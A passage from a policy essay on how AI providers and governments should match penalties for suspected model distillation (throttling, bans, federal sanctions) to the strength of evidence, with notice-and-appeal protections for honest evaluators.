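Only the concealed campaign meets both conditions. The bias audit uses false names but trains no model, and the research model is trained without fraud. Under H.R. 8283, either false credentials or a breach of a training ban would be enough once the other parts of its definition are met. Maldonado's narrower definition comes closer, but it could still cover an auditor who works under an invented name unless it also required proof of training.

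Such proof is harder to get. The evidence Anthropic described in February concerns who sent the queries, not what they did with the answers. If the sender is a large AI laboratory that collected millions of worked solutions, the inference is strong. If it is a little-known contractor, investigators would need messages, payment records or an informant. Some guilty companies would escape sanctions for lack of evidence, and providers could only close their accounts.

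That is a drawback, because account closures alone don't seem to deter anybody. IAPS argues that the accused companies presumably knew they were breaking the terms and carried on. But sanctions do damage well beyond the target. Just Security warns that blocking sanctions would affect payments, hosting and licensing, and would raise difficult questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open models.

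Just Security also recommends keeping sanctions discretionary, so that a president can bargain by offering to withhold them. This makes sense for a laboratory that can promise to stop, but a university that officials have listed by mistake has nothing to offer in return.

### Matching the rule to the penalty

Different purposes can have different rules, because how sure a provider or a government should be depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that an account belongs to a distiller, B the benefit of acting if it does, and C the harm of acting if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (B + C).

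The benefits and costs in this table are invented, but the order of the penalties should hold for any plausible figures.

| Penalty | Benefit if guilty | Cost if innocent | Certainty needed | What the accuser should show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing an account for a week | 19 | 1 | 5% | Suspicious traffic, followed by notice and appeal |
| Permanent ban | 30 | 30 | 50% | Fraud that evades a restriction, disruption, or training a commercial rival |
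| Federal sanctions | 50 | 950 | 95% | Both fraud and training a commercial rival |

In the earlier base-rate example, 7% of the flagged accounts belonged to distillers after one check and 81% after a second. By these figures, the first result would justify slowing the accounts and the second would justify banning them, but neither would come close to justifying sanctions.

A temporary limit might therefore delay the benchmark run and the bias audit by a few days. Neither would lead to a ban, nor would the research model or the rival's evaluation. The safeguard map needs separate treatment because the danger lies in what the researcher publishes. A provider could refuse her individual requests and press her not to publish the prompts, without treating her questions as an attack.

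A provider left to itself will probably act on too little evidence. If it wrongly bans an evaluator, it loses one customer's fees, while the public loses the audit. If the provider weighs only its own small loss instead of C, even a permanent ban looks worthwhile at a very low probability of guilt. This is the best reason to require notice and appeal by law or through a binding safe harbor.

The European Union already has similar rules for online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a platform must suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. It must also consider how serious the misuse was and, where it can tell, what the user intended. An API provider could follow the same principles, giving a reason for each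 limit and answering appeals by a set deadline.

### When the provider has to act first

This scheme assumes there is time to gather evidence, and a provider often has none. It must decide while the queries are arriving, before it can know their purpose or the harm they will do, and it cannot take back an answer it has sent. The fake accounts Anthropic reported in February averaged about 690 exchanges each. At one query every ten seconds, an account could send that many in under two hours. A 24-hour warning would have let nearly all of them finish, and the operators would have replaced the accounts anyway.

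This objection is strong enough to rule out making a provider wait for proof before it does anything. Unlike European platforms, which warn first, the provider has to be able to slow or pause an account based on traffic alone, then immediately explain why. It needn't reveal which signal triggered the limit, since "we have limited this account because its traffic resembles distillation" is enough for an honest tester to respond with a test plan.

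The objection is much weaker against stricter rules for harsher penalties. Pausing an account stops the answers, so the provider can then take a week to decide on a permanent ban. Governments considering sanctions have months. Urgency also doesn't justify the agencies' advice to secretly alter the answers a suspected distiller receives, because an evaluator mistaken for a distiller can't appeal a change they don't know about.

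Temporary limits would still do honest testers some harm. A week's pause can ruin a study if the provider updates the model in the meantime, and evaluators would be paused more often than ordinary customers because their traffic looks more suspicious. A provider could also renew a one-week limit every week and so effectively ban a critic without proving anything. Temporary limits should therefore expire unless the provider can produce the evidence it would need for a ban.
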